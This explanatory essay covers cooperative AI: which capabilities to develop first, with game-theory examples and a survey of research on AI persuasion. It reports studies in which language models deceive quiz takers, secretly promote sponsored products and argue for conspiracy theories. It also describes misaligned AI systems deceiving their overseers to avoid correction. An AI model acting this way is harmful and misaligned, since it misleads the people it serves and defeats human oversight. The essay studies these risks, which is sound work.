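# Choosing which cooperative capabilities of AI to develop first

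## Cooperation problems and the case for choosing what to develop first

Cooperative AI is the study of how people, organisations and AI systems with partly different goals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. This matters in practice because AI agents increasingly act for a person or organisation, called the principal, and meet agents that act for other principals. For example, a self-driving car crossing three lanes of traffic needs the cars in those lanes to make room, but the people in those cars have their own reasons to hurry.

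Cooperative capabilities are the abilities and tools that help agents find mutually better outcomes and keep to them. Many of these capabilities can also be used to cause harm. An agent that reads others well can also deceive them, and an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Since 2020, some researchers have argued for first developing the capabilities that help cooperation more than they help harm, rather than advancing all of them at the same pace. Their argument combines the game theory of cooperation with an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive.

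### A game with mixed motives

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard simple model of a cooperation problem. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So two players who reason correctly get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Better information would not help, because neither has misunderstood the rules or the other's aims.

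Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A and B both prefer getting 3 each to getting 1 each. Their interests conflict over the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, since each of these is best for one player and worst for the other.

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and seven researchers at the AI company DeepMind set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). The paper places mixed-motive games in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's, to pure conflict, as in chess. It argues that AI research had spent too much of its effort on pure conflict. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and in the great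 majority of them the players have some interest in common. Yet the celebrated results in multi-agent AI came from backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues also counted citations, using keywords as a rough proxy for the kind of game. Papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning directed about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

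### Four groups of capability

To do better than 1 and 1, agents would need capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues sort into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. It includes theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. Sometimes cooperation fails only because understanding is missing. For example, suppose two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem and would like company, while the other will happily work on anything as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first prefers, they may choose different problems, which leaves both worse off. Understanding doesn't have to involve deliberate reasoning, so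 an agent whose behaviour has simply adapted to its partners through training also counts. More understanding can sometimes make cooperation harder. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players who reason far enough ahead see that both will defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start, whereas players who reason less far ahead may keep cooperating.

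Communication lets agents tell each other what they would otherwise have to guess. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. An announcement can be enough to solve this problem, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to follow through. Communication becomes less effective as interests diverge. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver who hears "I am going straight" may pretend not to have heard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bare promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because the player who hears it gains by defecting whether or not they believe it. Honest communication between agents with conflicting interests needs extra support, such as signals that a dishonest agent would lose by sending, or rules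 that make telling the truth each agent's best option.

Commitment is the ability to bind one's own future action. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3. The commitment has to be conditional, because if A were bound to cooperate whatever B did, B would defect and get 5. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish a unilateral commitment, which an agent can make without anyone's consent, from a multilateral commitment, such as a contract, which takes effect only when all its parties accept it. Conditional promises made separately can add up to something like a contract. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. The paper lists reputation,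 delegation to a trusted party, contracts and tamper-resistant hardware as ways for an agent to bind itself.

Institutions, finally, are the rules, norms and organisations that alter the game. One way to alter the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat it. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that A and B will play another, and suppose each follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good". A player who keeps to the rule can expect a total of 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating yields at least as much as defecting whenever *p* is one half or more. Institutions can also fine defectors, publish records of past conduct, or appoint a mediator, a trusted third party that can act, make recommendations or hold information for agents who choose to use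 it.

Solving real problems usually takes several of these capabilities at once. Dafoe and colleagues use the example of pandemic preparation. Governments have to understand one another well enough to agree on a fair split of the costs, report outbreaks reliably, and commit not to seize one another's supplies in a crisis. They also have to build institutions to support all of this.

### Why the same abilities can do harm

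Each of the four groups includes some dual-use capabilities, which serve harmful ends as well as cooperative ones. Dafoe and colleagues observe that knowing another party's beliefs and weaknesses also helps with coercion, which means getting something from someone by threats or force. An agent that learns to send messages others accept as honest has learned something useful for lying. Insight into institutions can help a ruler secure obedience. Groups can also collude, cooperating in ways that harm people or agents outside the group, as when firms coordinate on prices.

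With the payoffs already given, a small change in A's rule can shift most of the gain to A. Suppose again that A can bind itself before B chooses, but now picks a greedier rule. A will defect if B defects, and will cooperate with probability 0.4 if B cooperates. B can expect 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so the threat succeeds. B cooperates, and A can expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.2. Both players got 3 when A used the same power to bind itself to the earlier rule.

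One possible response is to advance all cooperative skills, and Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that large, widely shared gains in them would be good on balance. Anyone who favors developing some skills before others needs to explain why the order matters.

### Differential technological development

That account comes from work on catastrophic risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. For some technologies, such as a machine that copies itself in the wild, he thought a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he argued that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards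 of others, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack.

Bostrom added that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless countries that one judges responsible make them first. This rule already involves two later concerns of Cooperative AI, namely whether an advance favours one kind of use over another and who ends up holding it. His examples also show how much a proposed order depends on the forecast behind it. In 2002 he put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could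 help with all the other risks.

Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Dafoe was one of the five authors. They took climate policy as their model, since governments there have deliberately brought forward low-emission technologies to limit the damage from others. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink and colleagues set risk-increasing technologies against three classes that reduce risk:

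- Safety technologies modify the risky technology so that it does less harm. Carbon capture at a coal-fired power station is an example.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and lower the danger from it, as a vaccine does against a pathogen.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as wind power does in place of coal.

The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation.

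Their co-author Anders Sandberg examined past attempts to hold technologies back in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws partly on the joint paper. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret and have strong reasons to do so. The American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is so easy to copy. An algorithm that helps software agents negotiate or model one another is far more like encryption than like a uranium plant. For cooperative capabilities, then, the slowing half of Bostrom's formula looks unlikely to achieve much, which leaves mainly the choice of what to speed up, the half Sandberg also prefers.

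Seat belts are a common illustration of why the order of development matters. The number of people who die on the roads depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars, even if the world ends up with both. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, uses this example but notes as a weakness that hardly anyone could have known how much seat belts would matter before the first car accidents. The analogy also fits AI cooperation imperfectly, because seat belts are plainly a safety technology, while theory of mind or the ability to commit would protect or endanger people depending on who used them. Planners therefore have to assess cooperative capabilities one at a time rather than treat them all as protective and accelerate them together.

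### How the two ideas came together

Brian Tomasik's essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) made an early link between differential development and cooperation. It drew on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's broader version of Bostrom's idea, which called for progress on AI's safety to outpace progress on its power. Tomasik also wanted faster progress on social institutions for cooperation, philosophical reflection and a more cosmopolitan outlook. He argued that an arms race pushes each developer to build whatever can win, even if that sacrifices what the developer would have preferred. If institutions can restrain the race, rivals gain time to work out a compromise that serves all of them better. He conceded that more knowledge and resources can still leave some parties worse off if others use theirs for ends those parties oppose.

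Tomasik was writing about cooperation among people over how to build AI. The 2020 paper extended the question to the abilities of AI systems themselves. In its closing pages, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for cooperation as opposed to coercion. Their candidates include cheap talk that a listener is free to ignore, trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. They also wonder whether multilateral commitments such as contracts favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. They offer these ideas as plausible guesses for others to investigate. But they warn that cooperative capabilities may be hard to separate from coercive ones, because competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperative skill, and agents that learn to cooperate under such pressure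 may also learn to coerce.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with $15 million in philanthropic backing, became an institutional base for work on the question. Its earliest listed grant dates from 2021, and its trustees include Dafoe and Thore Graepel, another author of the 2020 paper. On 10 March 2022 the foundation held an online seminar by Jesse Clifton, who worked both there and at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London. The abstract of their talk, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), begins with the observation that skills that help an agent perform well among other agents can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. Clifton and Martin therefore argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use,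 an approach they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They added that recognising such progress requires a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and presented early work on both.

The phrase came into wider use. The Cooperative AI Foundation now describes its aim as significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on dual-use ones. Because the aim is relative, a project can advance both, provided it advances the cooperative capabilities more. BlueDot Impact's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* is a course unit on the subject for newcomers to the field. But the Foundation's own course says that what differential development would look like in cooperative AI is an important and difficult question, still without a clear answer. The Foundation advises researchers to consider the risks whenever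 they choose a research direction or decide what to publish, and to ask safety-minded colleagues when in doubt.

No single founding text lists the three criteria researchers now use to make such choices. Readers have to assemble them from the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues and from the Cooperative AI Foundation's mission page and grant rules. The first criterion, asymmetric benefit, means that a capability helps cooperation more than it helps coercion, deception or collusion. It comes from the paper's closing questions and the mission page's contrast between cooperative and dual-use capabilities. The second, robustness to misuse, means that a capability stays safe or does little harm even when a hostile or misaligned agent has it. This criterion has the weakest basis in the texts, and its nearest source is the question in the foundation's *Assessment Criteria* of whether a project might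 contribute to more dangerous systems. The third, neglect, means that the work would not happen, or not soon, without the funder's support. It appears explicitly in the *Assessment Criteria*, under which a proposal with significant commercial potential is less likely to score well.

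## Asymmetric benefit: does a capability help cooperation more than coercion?

Selecting capabilities for asymmetric benefit makes sense only if some cooperative capabilities do more harm than good, or much less good than others. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance, in which case selection would seldom matter. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and support it with two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

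### The case for advancing cooperative skill in general

Agents who cooperate gain by definition, because cooperating means improving their joint welfare. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, but Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh this harm when the skill is widespread. The definition doesn't guarantee that, however. If two bidders at an auction agree to keep the price down, they might gain 2 each while the seller loses 5. The paper's own examples of harm include criminals who rely on cryptocurrencies and dark-web reputation systems, and nations whose growing cohesion endangers their rivals. Spreading the skill more widely helps outsiders who can use it to join the bargain or organise against it, but it does little for the seller, who can't negotiate over an agreement the bidders keep secret. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument depends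 on the social context and the kind of skill, and they leave open when it holds.

Their other theoretical argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel, much as the balance between two chess players hardly changes when both train. Cooperative gains, by contrast, add up, and they may also spread, since an agent benefits from having better cooperators around it. The argument that coercive gains cancel is strongest where coercion only transfers wealth. If A becomes able to extract 2 from B, and B becomes able to extract 2 from A, both end up where they started, apart from whatever each spends on attack and defence. The argument also requires the two sides to improve at a similar pace.

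Dafoe and colleagues concede that the argument is weaker for threats that destroy things, though they expect deterrence to have much the same effect. Their example is that nuclear-armed leaders have greatly moderated their aggression towards one another. But deterrence lowers the chance of a war while raising the damage one would do, so the expected damage depends on both. Suppose a new weapon raises the damage from 10 to 100 and cuts the yearly chance of war from 10% to 2%. Expected damage doubles, from 1 to 2 a year, yet thirty years of peace would still be more likely than not. A few decades of peace are therefore weak evidence that destructive capabilities have cancelled out.

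Skilled agents may also end up in a fight that all of them would rather avoid. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that capability alone may not keep artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with roughly human breadth of ability, out of costly conflict. He calls a conflict costly when some other outcome would have been better for every party. He also argues that a conflict costly to people might not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. The systems would then have little reason to hold back, and deterrence between them would do little to protect anyone else.

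The historical argument is that large cooperative structures have generally done better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, individuals formed colonies, and tribes gave way to cities, states and eventually a global economy. This record shows which groups lasted and grew, but not that welfare rose for their members or for the groups they displaced. And if competition between groups drove these transitions, as Dafoe and colleagues think plausible, the surviving groups may have been good at coercing outsiders as well as at working together.

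The hypothesis could still be true, but it concerns the combined effect of large gains spread among many agents. A funder chooses between particular projects, whose results may reach a few agents first. Even if a set of capabilities is good on balance, the world might be better off getting some of them later or not at all.

### Scoring a capability across environments

The selective view starts from the Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of a cooperative capability as one that raises social welfare in a wide range of environments. One way to make this precise is to compare welfare with and without the capability in each environment, and then weight each difference by how common the environment is:

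*B*(*c*) = Σₑ *w*ₑ [*W*ₑ(with *c*) − *W*ₑ(without *c*)]

Here *c* is the capability, *e* is an environment, *W*ₑ is the total welfare of everyone affected in that environment, and *w*ₑ is the share of encounters that take place there. The shares add up to one. A capability is beneficial on balance if *B*(*c*) is above zero, and a funder with one grant would prefer the capability with the higher *B*(*c*).

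Suppose there are only two environments, dilemmas and threat situations. In a dilemma, a unilateral commitment device adds 4 to total welfare, as when two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma move from 1 each to 3 each. In a threat situation, it reduces total welfare by 3 because some threats fail and are carried out. A second device works only if every party consents. It also adds 4 in dilemmas, but has no effect in threat situations because the target would refuse. If *d* is the share of dilemmas, the unilateral device changes total welfare by an average of 4*d* − 3(1 − *d*), or 7*d* − 3, and the device requiring consent changes it by 4*d*.

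| Share of encounters that are dilemmas | Unilateral device | Device needing consent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 0 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The unilateral device is worth having only if dilemmas make up at least 3/7 (about 43%) of encounters. Two people who agree about what the device does can therefore disagree about whether to fund it, if one expects dilemmas to make up 60% of encounters and the other expects 20%. They would not disagree in this way about the device that requires consent, because it does at least as well as having no device, whatever the share of dilemmas.

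The mix of environments is hard to forecast, partly because a capability can change it. Agents that can commit to threats have a reason to look for chances to make them. If 60% of encounters are dilemmas when the unilateral device is introduced, and that share then drops to 40%, the device's score falls from 1.2 to −0.2. Rare environments also matter if the losses in them are large enough. A capability that gains 4 in 99% of encounters and loses 500 in the remaining 1% scores about −1. The foundation's phrase "a wide range of environments" leaves open whether such a capability would qualify.

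Existing tests of cooperation involve the same choice. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) proposes a measure of cooperative intelligence for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It adapts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and adds that a cooperative agent must also do well with many kinds of partner. The measure includes only settings where an agent succeeds if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain, so pure threat situations have a weight of zero and the two devices in the example would both score 4.

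*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to measure cooperation among language models. One criterion for the game's design addresses harmful skills by requiring that skilled play draw more on abilities that help all the players cooperate than on other abilities. For example, the best stable outcomes for the group should involve little betrayal and few deals at other players' expense. A high score is therefore better evidence of the desired skills, but it doesn't show what an agent with those skills would do in a game that rewards betrayal.

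Adding up welfare can also hide coercion. Under A's greedy rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can expect 4.2 and B 1.2, a total of 5.4. That is 3.4 more than the total of 2 under mutual defection, and even B is slightly better off, but it is 0.6 less than the total of 6 under mutual cooperation. So whether A's threat counts as a gain or a loss depends on what would have happened without the capability. The total also gives no extra weight to B's small share, so anyone who objects to how the greedy rule splits the gains has to add a term for fairness.

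### Cheap talk and the freedom to ignore it

When nobody can confidently estimate the mix of environments, the safest choice is a capability whose nature gives some reason to expect no harm in any of them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest skill in cheap talk as a candidate. Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and may be false. They reason that an agent can ignore such messages if listening doesn't benefit it.

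Suppose a listener knows how much it earns on average by ignoring messages and by acting on them. It can choose the better policy, so opening a communication channel can't leave it worse off on average than ignoring messages would. A speaker who wants influence therefore has to send messages worth acting on. The target of a threat backed by a binding commitment can't protect itself this way, because ignoring the threat brings the penalty.

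The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers gave agents an extra reward for sending messages that changed what another agent did next. In earlier studies, self-interested agents had failed to learn to use a messaging channel. An agent rewarded for influencing others might do so by getting in their way, but the researchers argued that messages avoid this problem because the listener can ignore one that contains no useful information.

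Game theory gives partial support. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises classic results showing that talk can become informative once interests align closely enough, and that a good track record or repeated dealings can also make a speaker credible. But being able to ignore messages protects the listener only if the listener knows whether *v* is above or below *u* and can stop listening without penalty. It also doesn't protect third parties. For example, two bidders planning to cheat a seller both benefit from talking to each other.

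Language models do not always meet even the first condition. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an experiment with a four-player Stag Hunt in which letting the models broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The paper then adds agents that signal cooperation but then defect. Some models mostly switched to defection after detecting the betrayal. Others were free to ignore the messages but kept trying to cooperate despite repeated exploitation, which left the defectors with significantly higher payoffs.

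### Can people ignore a persuasive AI?

Most evidence on human listeners comes from research on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. They moved it 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

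The advantage seems to come mainly from the volume of information. An AI held to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, so listeners like these can't separate good messages from bad ones.

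In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. It is also unclear whether anyone was harmed, since policy opinions have no agreed correct answers and a gift to charity may do good. Participants also had no payment at stake in the policy discussions, so they had less reason to be wary.

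An earlier project gives more reason to think that a model can be persuasive without being honest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with a total sample of 76,977, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

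A fairer test of the argument gives listeners a reason to reject bad advice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025) offered 888 people money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a human or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others. The researchers warned quiz takers that a partner's input might not be helpful. People working alone got 70.2% right. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 used its own control group and partly different questions, so its figures are not strictly comparable.

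| Partner | Change in accuracy when truthful (points) | Change when deceptive (points) | Share of truthful advice needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +7.8 | −7.8 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 | 68% |

The last column applies the weighted sum to these results, treating truthful and deceptive partners as the two environments. With Claude, for example, the sum is 12.2*h* − 15.1(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of truthful advice. It reaches zero when about 55% of the advice is truthful. These thresholds are rough because the estimates have sizeable margins of error. Still, they contradict the simple form of the cheap-talk argument, which implies that deceptive advice should not harm listeners who can ignore it.

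Listeners learned to some extent. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their compliance with its right answers did not decline significantly. If the fall in compliance with wrong answers was steady, people would still have chosen the wrong answer about 39% of the time by the tenth question, compared with about 30% for people working alone. A longer relationship might have closed the gap, but many real encounters are shorter than ten questions, and few reveal who was right.

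Bad advice is even harder to ignore when it comes with help the listener wants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles had secretly been marked as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. Among those using a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. When chatbot users were warned in advance and the sponsored books were labelled, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant. These readers could have ignored the chatbot's recommendations, but they would then have lost its help in searching the catalogue. Being steered towards sponsored books may have done them little harm, since they kept their book instead of taking a dollar about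 as often as readers who had used the search page.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) raises the possibility that persuasion on opposite sides of an argument will cancel out, much like the earlier argument about coercive skill. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly matched the two sides would be. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale or lowered it by 12.1, and the difference in size was not significant. The effects could therefore cancel out if people hear both sides equally. But a shop's chatbot has no opponent in the conversation,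 and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when rival campaigns have the same access to AI, the companies that supply it can decide which positions it will argue.

Costello and colleagues did find ways to favour the truth. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In another experiment, standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments, raised belief in conspiracies by only 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11. Even without that instruction, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory when told to promote it. In these cases the asymmetry came from a limit on the speaker, which is closer to norms against lying, another candidate on Dafoe and colleagues' list, than to the listener's freedom to ignore. The limit was also incomplete. GPT-4o could still mislead people by selecting true facts and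 leaving out their context, and three other leading models mostly promoted the conspiracy when told to.

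## Robustness to misuse: what happens when the wrong agent has the capability?

The weighted sum for asymmetric benefit assumes a fixed mix of encounters, but a hostile agent chooses its own. In the earlier example, the unilateral commitment device produces an average gain of 3.3 if 90% of encounters are dilemmas, but it causes a loss of 3 in every threat situation, and an extortionist who gets it will look only for those. If 999 ordinary users have one encounter each, their combined gain is about 3,300. A single extortionist can cancel that gain with about 1,100 threats, which is a lot of work for a person but very little for software that runs in many copies.

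Robustness to misuse concerns the worst case. An assessor considers who is likely to obtain the capability, picks whoever would do the most harm with it, and estimates the loss to everyone else. An estimate of the capability's average effect could also account for an extortionist, but only if the assessor had predicted how active he would be. The worst-case loss depends on what the capability adds to the holder's existing powers, whether it works without the victim's consent, and whether anyone can withdraw access after release. Criminals, firms, states and misaligned AI systems differ on all of these points.

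### Criminals and aggressive users

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) suggests ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as case studies of threats. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attacker can lock the files without anyone's consent, but may struggle to convince the victim that paying will bring them back. A device for making binding promises would solve that problem, and more victims would pay. So the ability to keep promises can make extortion more profitable, even though it sounds harmless compared with the ability to commit to threats.

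A company that offers a capability as an online service can close a criminal's account, but it can't recall code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) once it has published them, because anyone can copy them. Companies can also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this protects victims only if the criminal can't turn to a comparable model.

### Firms and states

A firm may be able to coerce people without threatening them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a broad definition of coercion, in which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice. A search engine could do this to users who depend on it by hiding some of the results. The users agreed to use the service, but they can't object to losing options they never see. With AI, the firm could better estimate which options a particular user would otherwise have chosen.

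Regulators can order a firm to stop if they notice what it is doing. States are harder to restrain, because they can train their own models and answer to no higher authority. Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let people publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Societies already limit the commitments their members can make, and he asks how much would change if anyone could commit to anything. Courts have to enforce such legal limits, and they have little power over a government that is threatening another government.

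### Misaligned AI systems

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course warns that such a system would be much more dangerous if it were also good at influencing others, and therefore recommends great care in advancing these abilities until researchers are confident of solving alignment. Unlike a criminal, who has to obtain a capability from somewhere, a misaligned system may have acquired it in training. Its developers can retrain it or shut it down if they discover the problem, but discovery is less likely if the system is good at influencing its overseers. An overseer's approval is also poor evidence of consent if the system obtained it by deception.

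Withholding cooperative skills from AI systems has a drawback even when the concern is misuse. Clifton asks whether systems aligned with human goals could cooperate with misaligned ones. If they could, they might bargain instead of entering a destructive conflict, but it is hard to bargain with a system that can't make credible promises.

### Deciding case by case

The Foundation's course describes "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" as dual-use, whether they affect what others learn, how others behave or how others understand the world. One example is opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to steer how other agents change as they learn. If this is right, funders cannot draw up a list of safe capabilities and fund everything on it.

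Researchers would have to judge each project and publication separately, as the course advises. It recommends caution and outside advice because publishing or deploying something is often irreversible, while a group that holds a result back can still publish it later.

Outside advice also helps when several groups could publish the same result. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result to be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Groups can reduce this risk by consulting each other, though by less if their advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

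### Punishment

Strategic punishment is the hardest case for the test, because cooperation often depends on it. According to the Foundation's course, social norms can't function if agents can't punish those who break them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose an enforcer fines every defector 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3 = 2, instead of the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, instead of the 0 from cooperating. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

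The enforcer can use the same power to demand a payment of 2 from each player, with a fine of 3 for refusing. Paying is cheaper, so both pay. The fine has to be more than 2 to prevent defection, and the enforcer can demand almost as much as the fine. Any fine that upholds this norm therefore also lets the enforcer take most of the 3 that each player earns by cooperating. Better reasoning doesn't protect the players. As *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains, coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact and works because the victim rationally picks the only acceptable option.

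Upholding a norm and extorting money can both require a willingness to punish even when punishing no longer benefits the punisher. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, even when accepting would leave them with more money. Clifton notes that this is equivalent to carrying out a threat after the target has refused to give in. An AI system that learned from people to punish unfairness might therefore also have learned the willingness to carry out threats that makes an extortionist credible.

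Whether punishment is acceptable depends mostly on who holds the power to punish and under what rules. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of legal contracts, in which each party agrees in advance to be punished for breaking the agreement. They add that many people want parents to be able to restrain a child who runs towards a road, and want the state to have a monopoly on force. For AI agents, this reasoning favours building penalties into institutions over teaching individual agents to punish at their own discretion. For example, a trading platform could fine agents that break a published rule, so no agent would need to learn how to hurt another. The main risk would then be misuse by the platform's owner, but a court can at least hold the owner to the published rule.

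### Clifton's warning about research

Clifton published his agenda in January 2020, eleven months before the paper by Dafoe and colleagues. The agenda's section on the downsides of research into cooperation failures is a single paragraph. In it, Clifton warns that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He also warns that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, as some critics believe happened in Cold War strategy. He concludes that studying these dangers is a critical direction for research, but he gives no rule for deciding which results to withhold.

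The warning about idealised models applies even when the holder isn't hostile. In a standard model of a single encounter, a rational target ignores a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out, because a rational threatener would back down. A well-meaning government that relied on this model could provoke a disaster if its opponent, like the people who refuse unfair splits, was willing to accept a loss and carried out the threat. A test based only on the worst likely holder would miss this danger.

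### Measuring coercion between AI agents

Estimating how much a capability adds to coercion requires a way to measure coercion. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation funded a project by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, that aims to develop practical measures of the dual-use abilities used in coercion and to model the risks at different levels of ability.

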